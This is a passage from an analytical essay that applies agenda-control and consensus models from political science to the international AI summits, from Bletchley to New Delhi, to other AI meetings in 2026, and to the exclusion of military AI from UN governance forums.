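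*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that the theorem relies on assumptions that strongly favor the chair. It assumes that the chair knows every member's preferences and that members vote sincerely, even when they can barely tell two packages apart. It also assumes that the chair can choose the order of the votes and hold as many as needed, however far each package is from the one before.

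Feld and his colleagues calculated a limit on how far a chair can move the outcome. They represent each member's favourite package as a point on a map and draw every line that has no more than half of the points on either side. The "yolk" is the smallest circle that intersects all these lines. It is small when opinion is nearly balanced around a centre. If its radius is r, one vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the yolk's centre, and k votes can move it at most 2kr further.

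If the yolk has radius r = 1 and the default is 2 units from the centre, a chair who wants to reach a package 10 units out needs at least four votes. The packages will swing from one side of the map to the other, which members might notice. If a rule also limits each new proposal to within 6 units of the current one, a vote that starts 10 units out can move the package only about 0.6 units further. Moving towards the centre never takes more than two votes. Feld and colleagues expected the yolk to be small in most real voting bodies, which would make extreme outcomes hard to engineer.

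Many parliaments also require the default to enter the voting last. The chair's package must then beat the default directly, so the chair is again limited to making the best single offer that a majority will accept.

### Voters who think ahead

Strategic voting is a weaker defence against a chair than theorists long thought. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that if the chair has to announce the whole list of votes in advance, members who look ahead can rule out many of the outcomes that sincere voters would allow. But the earlier work had considered only one type of agenda. Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz showed in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) that the chair has more influence under the wider range of agendas that Congress actually uses, even when everyone votes strategically.

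Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, went further. Their chair announces nothing in advance and chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. One of their examples has four policies and three voters, who rank them like this:

- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

The chair, who has no vote, ranks four options from best to worst as W, X, Y, Z. The default is Z, which all three voters prefer to W. Over three rounds, the chair proposes Y, then X, then W. Every proposal passes, so the final outcome is W.

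The explanation starts with the last round, when the chair offers her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current default. A default of Z would end as Y, Y as X, and X as W. In the second round, voters offered Y in place of Z would therefore end up with X if they accepted and Y if they refused. Two of them prefer X, so Y would pass. This means that refusing Y in the first round leads to X, while accepting it leads to W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote yes. No voter has made a mistake, but the group ends up with W, which every voter likes less than Z, the policy it started with.

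This works only if, for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. The condition fails when policies vary along a single scale. A chair who wants 10 and starts from a default of 2 can get 8, but no majority will then move further up, however many rounds remain. With three or more dimensions, the condition almost always holds. Ali and colleagues conclude that a chair gains by bundling issues together, even settled ones. This is a reason to scrutinise a summit declaration that combines safety, energy use and development aid, though there are many innocent reasons to combine them.

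The chair also needs a deadline. Other theorists have found that open-ended negotiation severely constrains her, because members can always reopen the matter. Summits have firm deadlines, but they also tend to seek consensus, which is a serious obstacle for the chair. Ali and colleagues show that a chair who can offer side payments gets the outcome she wants under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, but under a consensus rule every member has a veto.

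All these models have a single chair who makes every proposal. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) studies how agendas form without assuming a particular procedure for proposing items, and reaches precise predictions instead of McKelvey's chaos. Giving ordinary members the right to make proposals may therefore limit a chair's power over the result as well as the list of topics.

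### Consensus and the guest list

Under a consensus rule, the member who wants the least change usually limits how far the text can move from the default. Suppose three states want 4, 6 and 9 on some scale, the default is 2, and the state at 9 drafts the text. Each state accepts any text at least as close to its preference as the default is, so the state at 4 accepts anything from 2 to 6, and the state at 6 accepts anything from 2 to 10. If all three must agree, the drafter can get at most 6.

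Now suppose the host does not invite the state at 4. The state at 6 prefers 9 to the default, since 9 is 3 points from its favourite and 2 is 4 points away. The drafter therefore writes 9 and gets it. The topic, the default and the drafter are the same, so the host's decision not to invite one state has moved the result by 3 points.

| States present | Rule | Who drafts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
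| 4, 6, 9 | All must agree | State at 9 | 6 |
| 6, 9 | All must agree | State at 9 | 9 |
| 4, 6, 9 | All must agree | State at 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 6, 9 | All must agree | State at 9 | 4 |
| 4, 6, 9 | Majority | State at 9 | 9 |

Under majority rule, the result is still 9 if the state at 4 attends, because the other two outvote it. Excluding that state changes the result only if it would have had a veto. A host that has promised consensus can therefore get the result of a majority vote by choosing whom to invite. Under consensus, inviting an additional state can have the opposite effect, since one that wants 3 lowers the result to 4 and one that is satisfied with the default blocks any change.

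This partly supports Velasco and colleagues' case for small groups, which can agree on stricter texts. But a state that doesn't sign has made no commitment. If the two signatories' conduct is at 9 and the absent state's stays at 2, the average is (9 + 9 + 2) / 3, or about 6.7, compared with 6 if all three sign the weaker text. If the absent state accounts for half of frontier AI development, the average weighted by share of development is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, which is lower than the 6 under the weaker text.

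### How well the models fit AI forums

Most of these models assume that the decision takes effect. Summit declarations aren't binding, which changes what a government will agree to. Suppose everyone expects a voluntary text to move conduct only halfway from the default to what the text says. With a default of 2, a text at 10 then produces conduct at 6. The deciding member, who wants 5, accepts this because 6 is closer to 5 than the default is. A chair who could get only 8 in a binding text can therefore write 10 in a voluntary one, although conduct would move only to 6 instead of 8. The more governments expect regulators to reuse the wording, the closer the voluntary text comes to a binding one.

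A member of an AI forum can also refuse to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did with the Paris summit's statement in 2025. The others can go ahead without it, so a refusal need not bring back the default. In the three-state example, the drafter at 9 can let the state at 4 refuse and still get the other state to agree to 9. The drafter will settle for 6 only if the third signature is worth at least 3 points to it. A government with leading AI developers on its territory can probably get that kind of concession, but a small country with the same formal right to refuse probably can't.

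Rival forums change the default. If delegates expect that another body will take up a question when talks fail and settle on 4, they compare the draft with 4 instead of 2, so the chair who could have had 8 now gets 6. A rival forum can also change a gatekeeper's decision. The gatekeeper who wanted 2 and kept the question closed at 3 would open it if a rival forum would otherwise settle on 6, because opening it leads to 5, which is closer to 2. Rival forums have these effects only if their authority is comparable. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the role of proposer would bring outcomes all the way to what the middle voter wants.

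Diplomats and company representatives negotiate professionally, so they are likely to look ahead more than the members of a flying club. But some arrive with fixed instructions and can't adapt when the order of business changes, so they behave much like sincere voters. The difference hardly matters in many AI forums, because they seldom vote. The results about voting order are most relevant to standards committees, which do vote. The setter and consensus models apply more widely, since they require only a draft, a default and somebody who can refuse.

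Measuring the effect of controlling the draft at a real summit requires estimating what each government would have accepted. Foreign ministries rarely publish that, so investigators will usually have to work with ranges. If the deciding government wanted 5 and the default was between 2 and 4, control of the draft was worth between 1 and 3 points.

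## Hosts, guests and topics at the AI summits

Foreign ministries rarely disclose what they would have accepted at a summit, but hosts publish programmes, guest lists and final texts. The main series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. It has no secretariat and no agreed way of choosing hosts or planning several years ahead, as Hickok, Mohan and colleagues complain in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026). Each host has therefore been able to plan its summit largely from scratch.

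### Bletchley Park

The British government wanted its summit to focus narrowly on frontier AI. *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) lists two dangers: people misusing AI, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and humans losing control of advanced systems. The government acknowledged that AI also raised problems of misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, but thought these were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. It named the processes at the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7. It also planned to admit only about 100 people, to keep the discussion focused.

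This was gatekeeping by scope clause, and it came with a published reason, which is more than many gatekeepers offer.

Officials knew that some people wanted a wider agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) lists biased systems, job losses and autonomous weapons among the concerns participants raised at events before the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that focusing on frontier AI could mean overlooking many other harms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy as other possible priorities.

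Two days before the 2023 AI Safety Summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners criticised it in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International and the main British and American trade union federations. They called the summit a "closed door event", preoccupied with speculation about remote risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of harm were people being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*).

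The programme was less one-sided than the letter suggests. The first day had eight roundtables, four on kinds of risk and four on what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. One of the risk roundtables covered AI's effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality. Its participants concluded that existing AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November*. They thus applied "existential", the word the protesters disliked, to the protesters' own concerns. The next day ministers discussed deepfakes and disinformation in elections, according to the UK government's summaries for 2 November (2023).

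Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative, denied a week later that the organisers had excluded bias. He told MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk, and that researchers from Britain's new AI Safety Institute had demonstrated a model giving less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. His testimony, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the fullest account of the organisers' thinking.

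*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, treated present harms and frontier risk very differently. It gave present harms a paragraph, affirming that fairness, bias and privacy were critically important, but set out a joint agenda only "for addressing frontier AI risk". That agenda had two items: building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and developing national policies such as safety testing.

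The guest list doesn't quite match the letter either. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees (2023) has 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 companies and industry bodies. It includes Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which both signed the letter, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It includes no trade unions, although the unions behind the letter represented tens of millions of workers. Most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met at the British Library instead, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

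Day two had its own invitation list. Sunak chaired a session for nine AI developers and a group of governments that Clifford called "like-minded". They agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release. Meanwhile Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a session for ministers from all 28 countries. The main result was an agreement to commission a scientific report.

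China took part only in the second of these. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain left China off its list of like-minded participants and declined to explain why, and that Beijing then announced that its vice minister had attended the ministerial meeting. Clifford's explanation was that Chinese AI companies don't serve Western customers and Western ones don't serve Chinese customers, and that such intrusive testing needed governments with a history of security cooperation.

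Both results fit the consensus model's prediction that smaller groups agree on stronger texts, but they don't prove it. Clifford said China had not disagreed about testing, but the organisers had decided early on never to discuss it with China, so nobody knows what China would have accepted.

At least one critic, Amba Kak, the head of AI Now, attended the second day. She told government leaders and company executives that a handful of firms were entrenching their dominance over the economy (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023), but the day's main agreements were still about testing and a scientific report.

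Clifford thought the summit's biggest achievement was putting AI safety on the international agenda. He said that when the organisers started planning, they would probably have been happy with that alone.

### Seoul and Paris

An MP asked Clifford whether the next two summits would also be about safety. He replied that it was up to the hosts, although Britain had pitched the series to them as the AI safety summit and they had accepted it on that basis. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants at Bletchley had also agreed to return to several more ambitious policies at the summits in Korea and France. These included giving voluntary commitments legal force and requiring developers, in some circumstances, to prove a model safe before deploying it.

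South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and invited "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society, in the words of the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024). Velasco and colleagues cite the summit as a precedent for discussing the opportunities of advanced AI alongside its risks. Leading developers also made their Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, so the agenda had widened slightly but still centred on safety.

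The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participants list has 20 countries, down from 28 in the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria joined the declaration but are not on the Seoul list, which includes no Latin American government and only one from Africa, Rwanda. Some may have declined an invitation, so this is weak evidence about what the hosts intended.

France made a bigger change in February 2025, when it called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it several tracks, including one on the future of work and one on innovation and culture. Velasco and colleagues thought this might attract more participants, but worried that it would bring in a much larger group of technology companies and draw the summit into disputes over issues such as how to govern social media.

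Many critics of Bletchley were also unhappy with the French summit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, complained that the main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability, and that speakers from industry notably outnumbered those from civil society. France had set up a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, but Hickok and colleagues found that their impact varied and that access to the main summit was restricted. France had moved the focus away from frontier risk, but mostly towards economic opportunity, which was not the change requested in the 2023 letter.

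The governments' final statement commended the first two summits for their work on safety and then focused mainly on wider access, openness, jobs and sustainability. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. A tougher text on security might have won over the British government, but it would probably have made an American signature even less likely.

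### New Delhi

India opened its February 2026 summit to the general public and recorded 600,000 participants, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). The summit was the first in the series held outside the richer countries. The organisers created working groups, accredited events in advance and included sessions run by civil society in the main programme. They arranged the summit around seven broad themes, or "chakras", including science and human capital.

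More than 90 countries signed the declaration, including the United States and China. Hickok and colleagues say it covers sovereignty, wider access to AI resources, and support for local innovation. They criticize it for not addressing human rights and for including no way to check whether governments keep their voluntary promises. The declaration seems to have been undemanding, as a text that so many governments will sign is likely to be.

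On the fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives, the organisers did not admit civil society. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, pointed out the paradox at a panel that the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. She also noted that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. The choice of dates can exclude people without a ban, although almost any week is bad for someone.

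The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, mapped the sessions on the programme. Alanoca and Okolo say the mapping confirmed that the organisers' commitment to "democratization" left little room for redistributing power and value, or for accountability. If so, the wording was a form of agenda control, because a session on democratising AI can be about either getting cheap computing power to start-ups or who owns the computers.

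People worried about severe risks had their own complaint, that safety had become less central to the summits. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, observed that safety and security had once defined the agenda but now had to compete with promises to accelerate AI and spread it. It expected the main track to achieve little on governance because the programme was so crowded. Alanoca and Okolo also saw a shift from governance and safety towards innovation and promoting national AI companies. They noticed that AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers, who had competed over Bletchley's agenda, were now both gathering at side events.

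| Summit and host | Official focus | What the host added | What shrank or dropped out | Who objected | Host's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley 2023, UK | Frontier AI: misuse and loss of control | Government testing of models; an international scientific report | Bias, jobs and other present harms, which had one roundtable of eight | More than 100 unions, rights groups and experts | Other forums already covered those harms; a small meeting stays focused |
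| Seoul 2024, South Korea and UK | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Opportunities; safety commitments by companies | Latin American governments and all but one African government | Hickok and colleagues, who say of every summit that outsiders had little influence | Clifford had said that later hosts would choose the scope |
| Paris 2025, France | "Action", with several tracks | Work, culture, the public interest | Frontier risk as the main subject | EFF, over discrimination and sustainability; the UK, over national security | To put AI to use for the public good |
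| New Delhi 2026, India | "Impact", with seven themes | Sovereignty, access to AI resources, public attendance | Safety as a priority; civil society on the main day | Hickok and colleagues; Alanoca and Okolo; Chatham House | To give priority to the needs of poorer countries |

### Meetings outside the series

Governments, UN agencies and companies also meet at AI events outside the summit series. A host's control is easier to see at some of these.

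Ireland held an invitation-only AI summit in Dublin in October 2026, while chairing the final negotiations over changes to the European Union's digital rules. Executives from companies and business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots, or 82%, according to *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026). Politicians and European commissioners had seven. The health panel included three pharmaceutical companies and an Irish biotechnology firm, but no health authority or patient representative. Ireland expected about 1,500 guests and did not publish their names.

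The last of the 45 slots went to a trade unionist, whom the organisers added after unions complained publicly in July. The unionist was to share ten minutes with an employers' group to discuss the changing world of work, so the complaint won only a small concession.

A host can also try to control what its guests say. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs an annual summit in Geneva called AI for Good. Alanoca and Okolo write that in 2025 its organisers censored the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane's remarks on AI's effects on society. Birhane says they went through her slides with her hours before her keynote and made her choose between cutting material and cancelling. She said the cuts included references to Israel and Palestine and criticism of named technology companies. A UN agency needs the support of its member states, and its staff might describe this as ordinary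 editing. But if Birhane's account is right, this is an unusually clear case of gatekeeping, because the organisers made a specific demand, on a known date, about identifiable slides. The gatekeeping was limited, since she still gave the talk.

In the autumn of 2026, several governments moved safety back up the agenda. Norway and Finland issued a call for control of frontier AI models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by late November. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), signatories promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but agreed to no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the first to sign,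 but Google, Meta, the United States and China were not.

The absentees could not block the call. Two weeks after the launch, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before selling in a market. This would change the default outcome, because a developer that refuses to sign can now carry on as before but would lose customers under Macron's proposal.

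Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. They linked safety to many countries' inability to test the models they import or respond when something goes wrong, which earlier hosts had mostly treated as a separate problem. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents and low-income countries have six. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. Neither demand belongs clearly under "safety" or "development", the labels the summits had usually used to divide their subjects.

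At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. In the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the summit also urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

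Because the hosts had planned no negotiated outcome, they did not have to satisfy the United States or China, but no government took on an obligation either. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his framework will soon need another sponsor.

The hosts kept military AI off the Bridgetown agenda. As a co-host, Guterres was still able to condemn autonomous weapons there, in a public conversation with Mottley, but a delegate with a proposal on the same subject had no session to present it in.

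### Did Bletchley shut out present harms?

The claim does well on the first of the four tests. People at the government's own events in October had asked it to consider these harms. The open letter probably came too late to change the programme, but the government had promised to use the results of its main pre-summit workshops in its planning.

The scope clause was also an identifiable act, but it narrowed the topics without removing them, so "shut out" is too strong. It would be more accurate to say that Britain kept present harms off the list of things governments agreed to do next, and that claim passes the second test. The unions' complaint about invitations also passes, because the host drew up a list of 86 organisations outside government that included no unions.

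The letter's claim that the frontier companies gained is only half convincing. Nine of them got into the smallest session, and they would presumably rather discuss future dangers than their own market power. But they also agreed to let governments test their models, and a broader summit might not have produced that agreement.

The British government's gain is clearer. A week later, MPs asked officials why the US government was drawing up detailed requirements for its agencies' use of AI while Britain relied on a voluntary standard for disclosing public-sector algorithms. Only six reports had appeared under that standard in more than a year. At a summit about present harms, the same question could have come up in front of 27 other countries.

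The complaint fails the fourth test for Europe but comes close to passing it for eight countries elsewhere. The Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act, so another roundtable at Bletchley would probably have changed little for Europeans. But CSIS counted nine participating countries that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Of these, only Ukraine belongs to the Council of Europe. The other eight had no seat in any of the four processes that Britain had named as the right place to discuss problems such as biased software. The UN had just announced a body on AI, but it could only advise.

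### Did Paris and New Delhi shut out catastrophic risk?

The evidence that somebody asked to discuss safety is stronger here, because the summits' own participants did. At Bletchley they agreed to take up tougher policies at the later summits in Korea and France, and both future hosts accepted that the series would be about safety. In January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues also advised governments to keep advanced AI as the summits' core subject.

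It is harder to find an act that kept safety out. France and India mostly added themes, and Chatham House describes safety as having to compete for attention, much as air pollution did in the cities Crenson studied. When a summit's hours are fixed, each added theme leaves less time for the others. If India's seven themes had equal time and one of them was safety, safety would have had about 14% of the programme. Present harms had one of Bletchley's eight day-one roundtables, or 12.5%. Both topics were demoted rather than shut out, so the two camps had similar grounds for complaint.

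Host governments and developers gained from the change. Hosts could promote national companies, and India used its summit to attract business for its technology sector. Developers faced less pressure to have their voluntary commitments made into law.

The safety camp clearly has a stronger case than Bletchley's critics on the last test. Velasco and colleagues found no other international forum dedicated to the most capable systems, so governments that lost the topic at Paris could not simply move it to another forum. Work continued at the safety institutes and on the scientific report, but neither could commit governments to anything.

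It is much less certain that a Paris summit focused on catastrophic risk would have produced a stronger agreement. The United States refused to sign even the mild text that France offered. If France had proposed binding safety rules and required consensus, Washington would very probably have blocked them, so France alone can't be blamed for the lack of a stronger agreement. France could have gone ahead with a smaller group, as Macron did with the Paris Call in 2026. But by then AI had become much more pressing for governments, and 135 leaders raised concerns about it at that year's UN General Assembly. The Paris Call's signatures in late 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what the same governments would have signed in early 2025.

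## Subjects excluded by mandate: military AI and the UN forums

France could turn the summit series away from frontier safety just 15 months after Bletchley because each host drew up its own programme. A scope clause, a written provision usually found in the text that creates a body or a law, lasts longer. It places subjects inside or outside the remit before the body has members or a meeting date. After that, nobody has to do anything to keep a subject out. The secretariat doesn't plan a session on it, specialists in it don't apply for seats, and if a delegate brings it up, the chair can point to the text.

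Opponents of a scope clause have to ask the body that wrote it to change it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. It requires two co-chairs to "identify the main topics" of each Dialogue, but they can't choose military AI, because the Assembly excluded it. The Assembly may reconsider these terms at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Any government that tries to renegotiate the clause then must expect others to try to renegotiate the parts that government likes, since the members adopted the whole text without a vote.

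### Three exclusions

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both from 2024, also exclude military AI, but the scope of the exclusion differs across the three texts.

| Text | Wording | Reach | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution 79/325 | The panel's and Dialogue's activities "are limited to the non-military domain" | No definition of "military", and no rule for systems with both kinds of use | Wording from earlier UN texts; no government named |
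| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Leaves out systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Systems that also have a civilian use stay in | The European Commission, then member governments |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" | Defence is out; states may also leave out national security activities, if these respect international law | The organisation's 1949 statute |

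The European Commission left exclusively military systems out of its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, and member governments extended the exclusion to defence and national security the following year. The official reasons were that the EU treaties make national security each member state's own responsibility and that international law is a better framework for military AI. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes defence. Its drafters had little choice, because the organisation's founding statute contains almost the same exclusion.

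The EU promotes military AI alongside civilian AI. The Commission's 2025 strategy for AI adoption names defence as one of 11 flagship sectors. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, calls this a departure from the EU's traditional separation of the two.

### How the words got into the UN text

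The published UN drafts show when the military exclusion appeared but not which government wanted it. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was limited to the non-military domain. At the same time, it was seeking support for its own voluntary declaration on military AI, which 54 countries backed, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024). This makes the United States a plausible but unproven source of the later exclusion.

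The phrase then spread to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments promised to create the panel and the Dialogue. That June, a draft of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) used "non-military domain" only in passages about cybersecurity and its skills and standards. The next draft removed it from those passages and applied it to the whole Compact. Kiki Fong Lim, who was following the talks on a mailing list, noticed the change in August and asked whether "military" covered national security in general, military intelligence, or soldiers acting against civilians during unrest. Anna Karakhanyan, another subscriber, replied that she also found the phrase hard to understand.

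A year later, the exclusion widened again as governments negotiated the resolution that set up the panel and the Dialogue. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations in February, contained no military exclusion. By mid-June a UN (2025) draft mentioned the non-military domain, but only to describe the Compact. The UN draft of 24 June stated that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. In July the UN's fourth revision extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, which restricted what the panel's 40 scientists could study. The Assembly adopted that version in August.

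On 17 June, before the text was adopted, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the draft could exclude many dual-use (civilian and military) systems, with clear implications for human rights. The next draft made the exclusion stricter. But none of the three changes that the campaign group recommended concerned the military clause, and the UN's summary of the adoption meeting records no government raising it. The complaint therefore easily passes the test of an identifiable act but only narrowly passes the test of a prior request.

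States with advanced military AI gained from the clause because no UN scientists would be assessing their systems. Supporters of the panel probably gained too, because a resolution that also covered military AI would likely have had trouble passing without a vote. In December 2025, 167 states voted for a separate Assembly resolution on military AI, but the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it.

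### The defence: weapons have their own forums

Defenders of the exclusion can point out that the UN already discusses military AI elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the Security Council debated AI and security in September 2025, one day before governments launched the Dialogue, where they left military questions aside. The Assembly's disarmament committee handles resolutions on military AI, and one of these led to the exchange in Geneva in June 2026. For more than a decade, governments have also discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Those discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon.

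Separate forums also let specialists do the work. Bruun and colleagues think governments chose Geneva for the June exchange partly because diplomats there had learned a lot from the weapons talks. Military AI is therefore in a better position than bias was for eight of the countries at Bletchley, which had no seat in any of the alternative forums Britain named.

Some questions don't fit clearly within any forum's mandate. The Geneva weapons talks concentrate on the law of armed conflict. When the Assembly held two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, many delegations welcomed the chance to discuss subjects the Geneva talks mostly left out, such as police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups. Software that helps a commander choose targets is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, and it has received less attention. The UN secretary-general received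 views from 73 states on autonomous weapons in 2024, but from only 31 on other military uses of AI a year later.

The division between civilian and military AI is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, because a developer can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. Early in 2026 the US government cut ties with Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) lists the UN Dialogue among the forums where governments might agree on red lines for such uses. The Dialogue's scope clause would probably allow governments to discuss domestic surveillance there, but not autonomous weapons.

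### The charge: one state can stop everything

Critics say that governments have put military AI in the forum where proposals are easiest to block. The weapons convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can prevent a decision. If, for illustration, each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28%. Under majority voting, the same proposal would almost certainly pass.

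The General Assembly can decide by vote, and in December 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The six opponents included Russia, the United States and Israel, each of which has an effective veto in the Geneva talks. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that many major military states want the subject to stay under the weapons convention because they can easily block anything they dislike there.

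Gatekeeping was even clearer at the UN Disarmament Commission in 2026. Many states wanted the Commission to agree on recommendations about emerging technologies. The United States opposed putting the item on the agenda, and because the Commission also works by consensus, it could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. At the June exchange, Russia then proposed the Commission as the forum for military AI.

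The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began years before anyone proposed the Dialogue, and in 2025 most governments still considered the weapons convention the best place for the subject, at least for the time being. This history doesn't support the claim that anybody moved the subject to a forum where they could block it. The scope clause also doesn't stop the Assembly from starting its own negotiations. The Dialogue could not have negotiated a weapons treaty anyway, because its only regular product is a summary by its co-chairs.

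Major powers can also frustrate an agreement without a veto. A separate series of summits on military AI, which the Netherlands started in 2023, produces voluntary texts that governments can endorse individually. About 60 countries, including the United States, backed the 2024 text, according to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of 20 principles, Digital Pakistan reported, and the United States and China declined.

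States have disagreed about the scope of the weapons talks. The mandate refers to "lethal" autonomous weapons, but most states wanted to drop the word because lethality depends on how a weapon is used and the qualifier might exempt systems that injure people or destroy property. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, arguing that it appears in the mandate. Bachrach and Baratz described this kind of appeal to existing rules as a form of nondecision. As a possible compromise, delegates turned to a Red Cross suggestion to keep the word but add that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded.

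States also argued over whether a weapon must *identify* targets, as well as select and attack them, to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore supported this requirement, partly to keep guided missiles out of the discussion. Others, including New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, thought it might make the group's work too narrow. Bruun and colleagues think these technical arguments reflect states' interests in how much a future agreement would cover.

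### What Geneva decided in November 2026

The convention's parties met in November 2026 to decide what should follow 13 years of discussion. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

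After an all-night session, the parties agreed to start drafting rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The parties did not decide whether the text will be binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) emphasises their failure to agree on a mandate for a binding ban. The Guardian blamed mainly Russia for that failure, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States.

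The previous mandate, from 2023, asked experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The new one asks them for the full text of an instrument, again by consensus. But the parties have postponed the most important question, the nature of the instrument, for a second time, and each of them can still block an answer.

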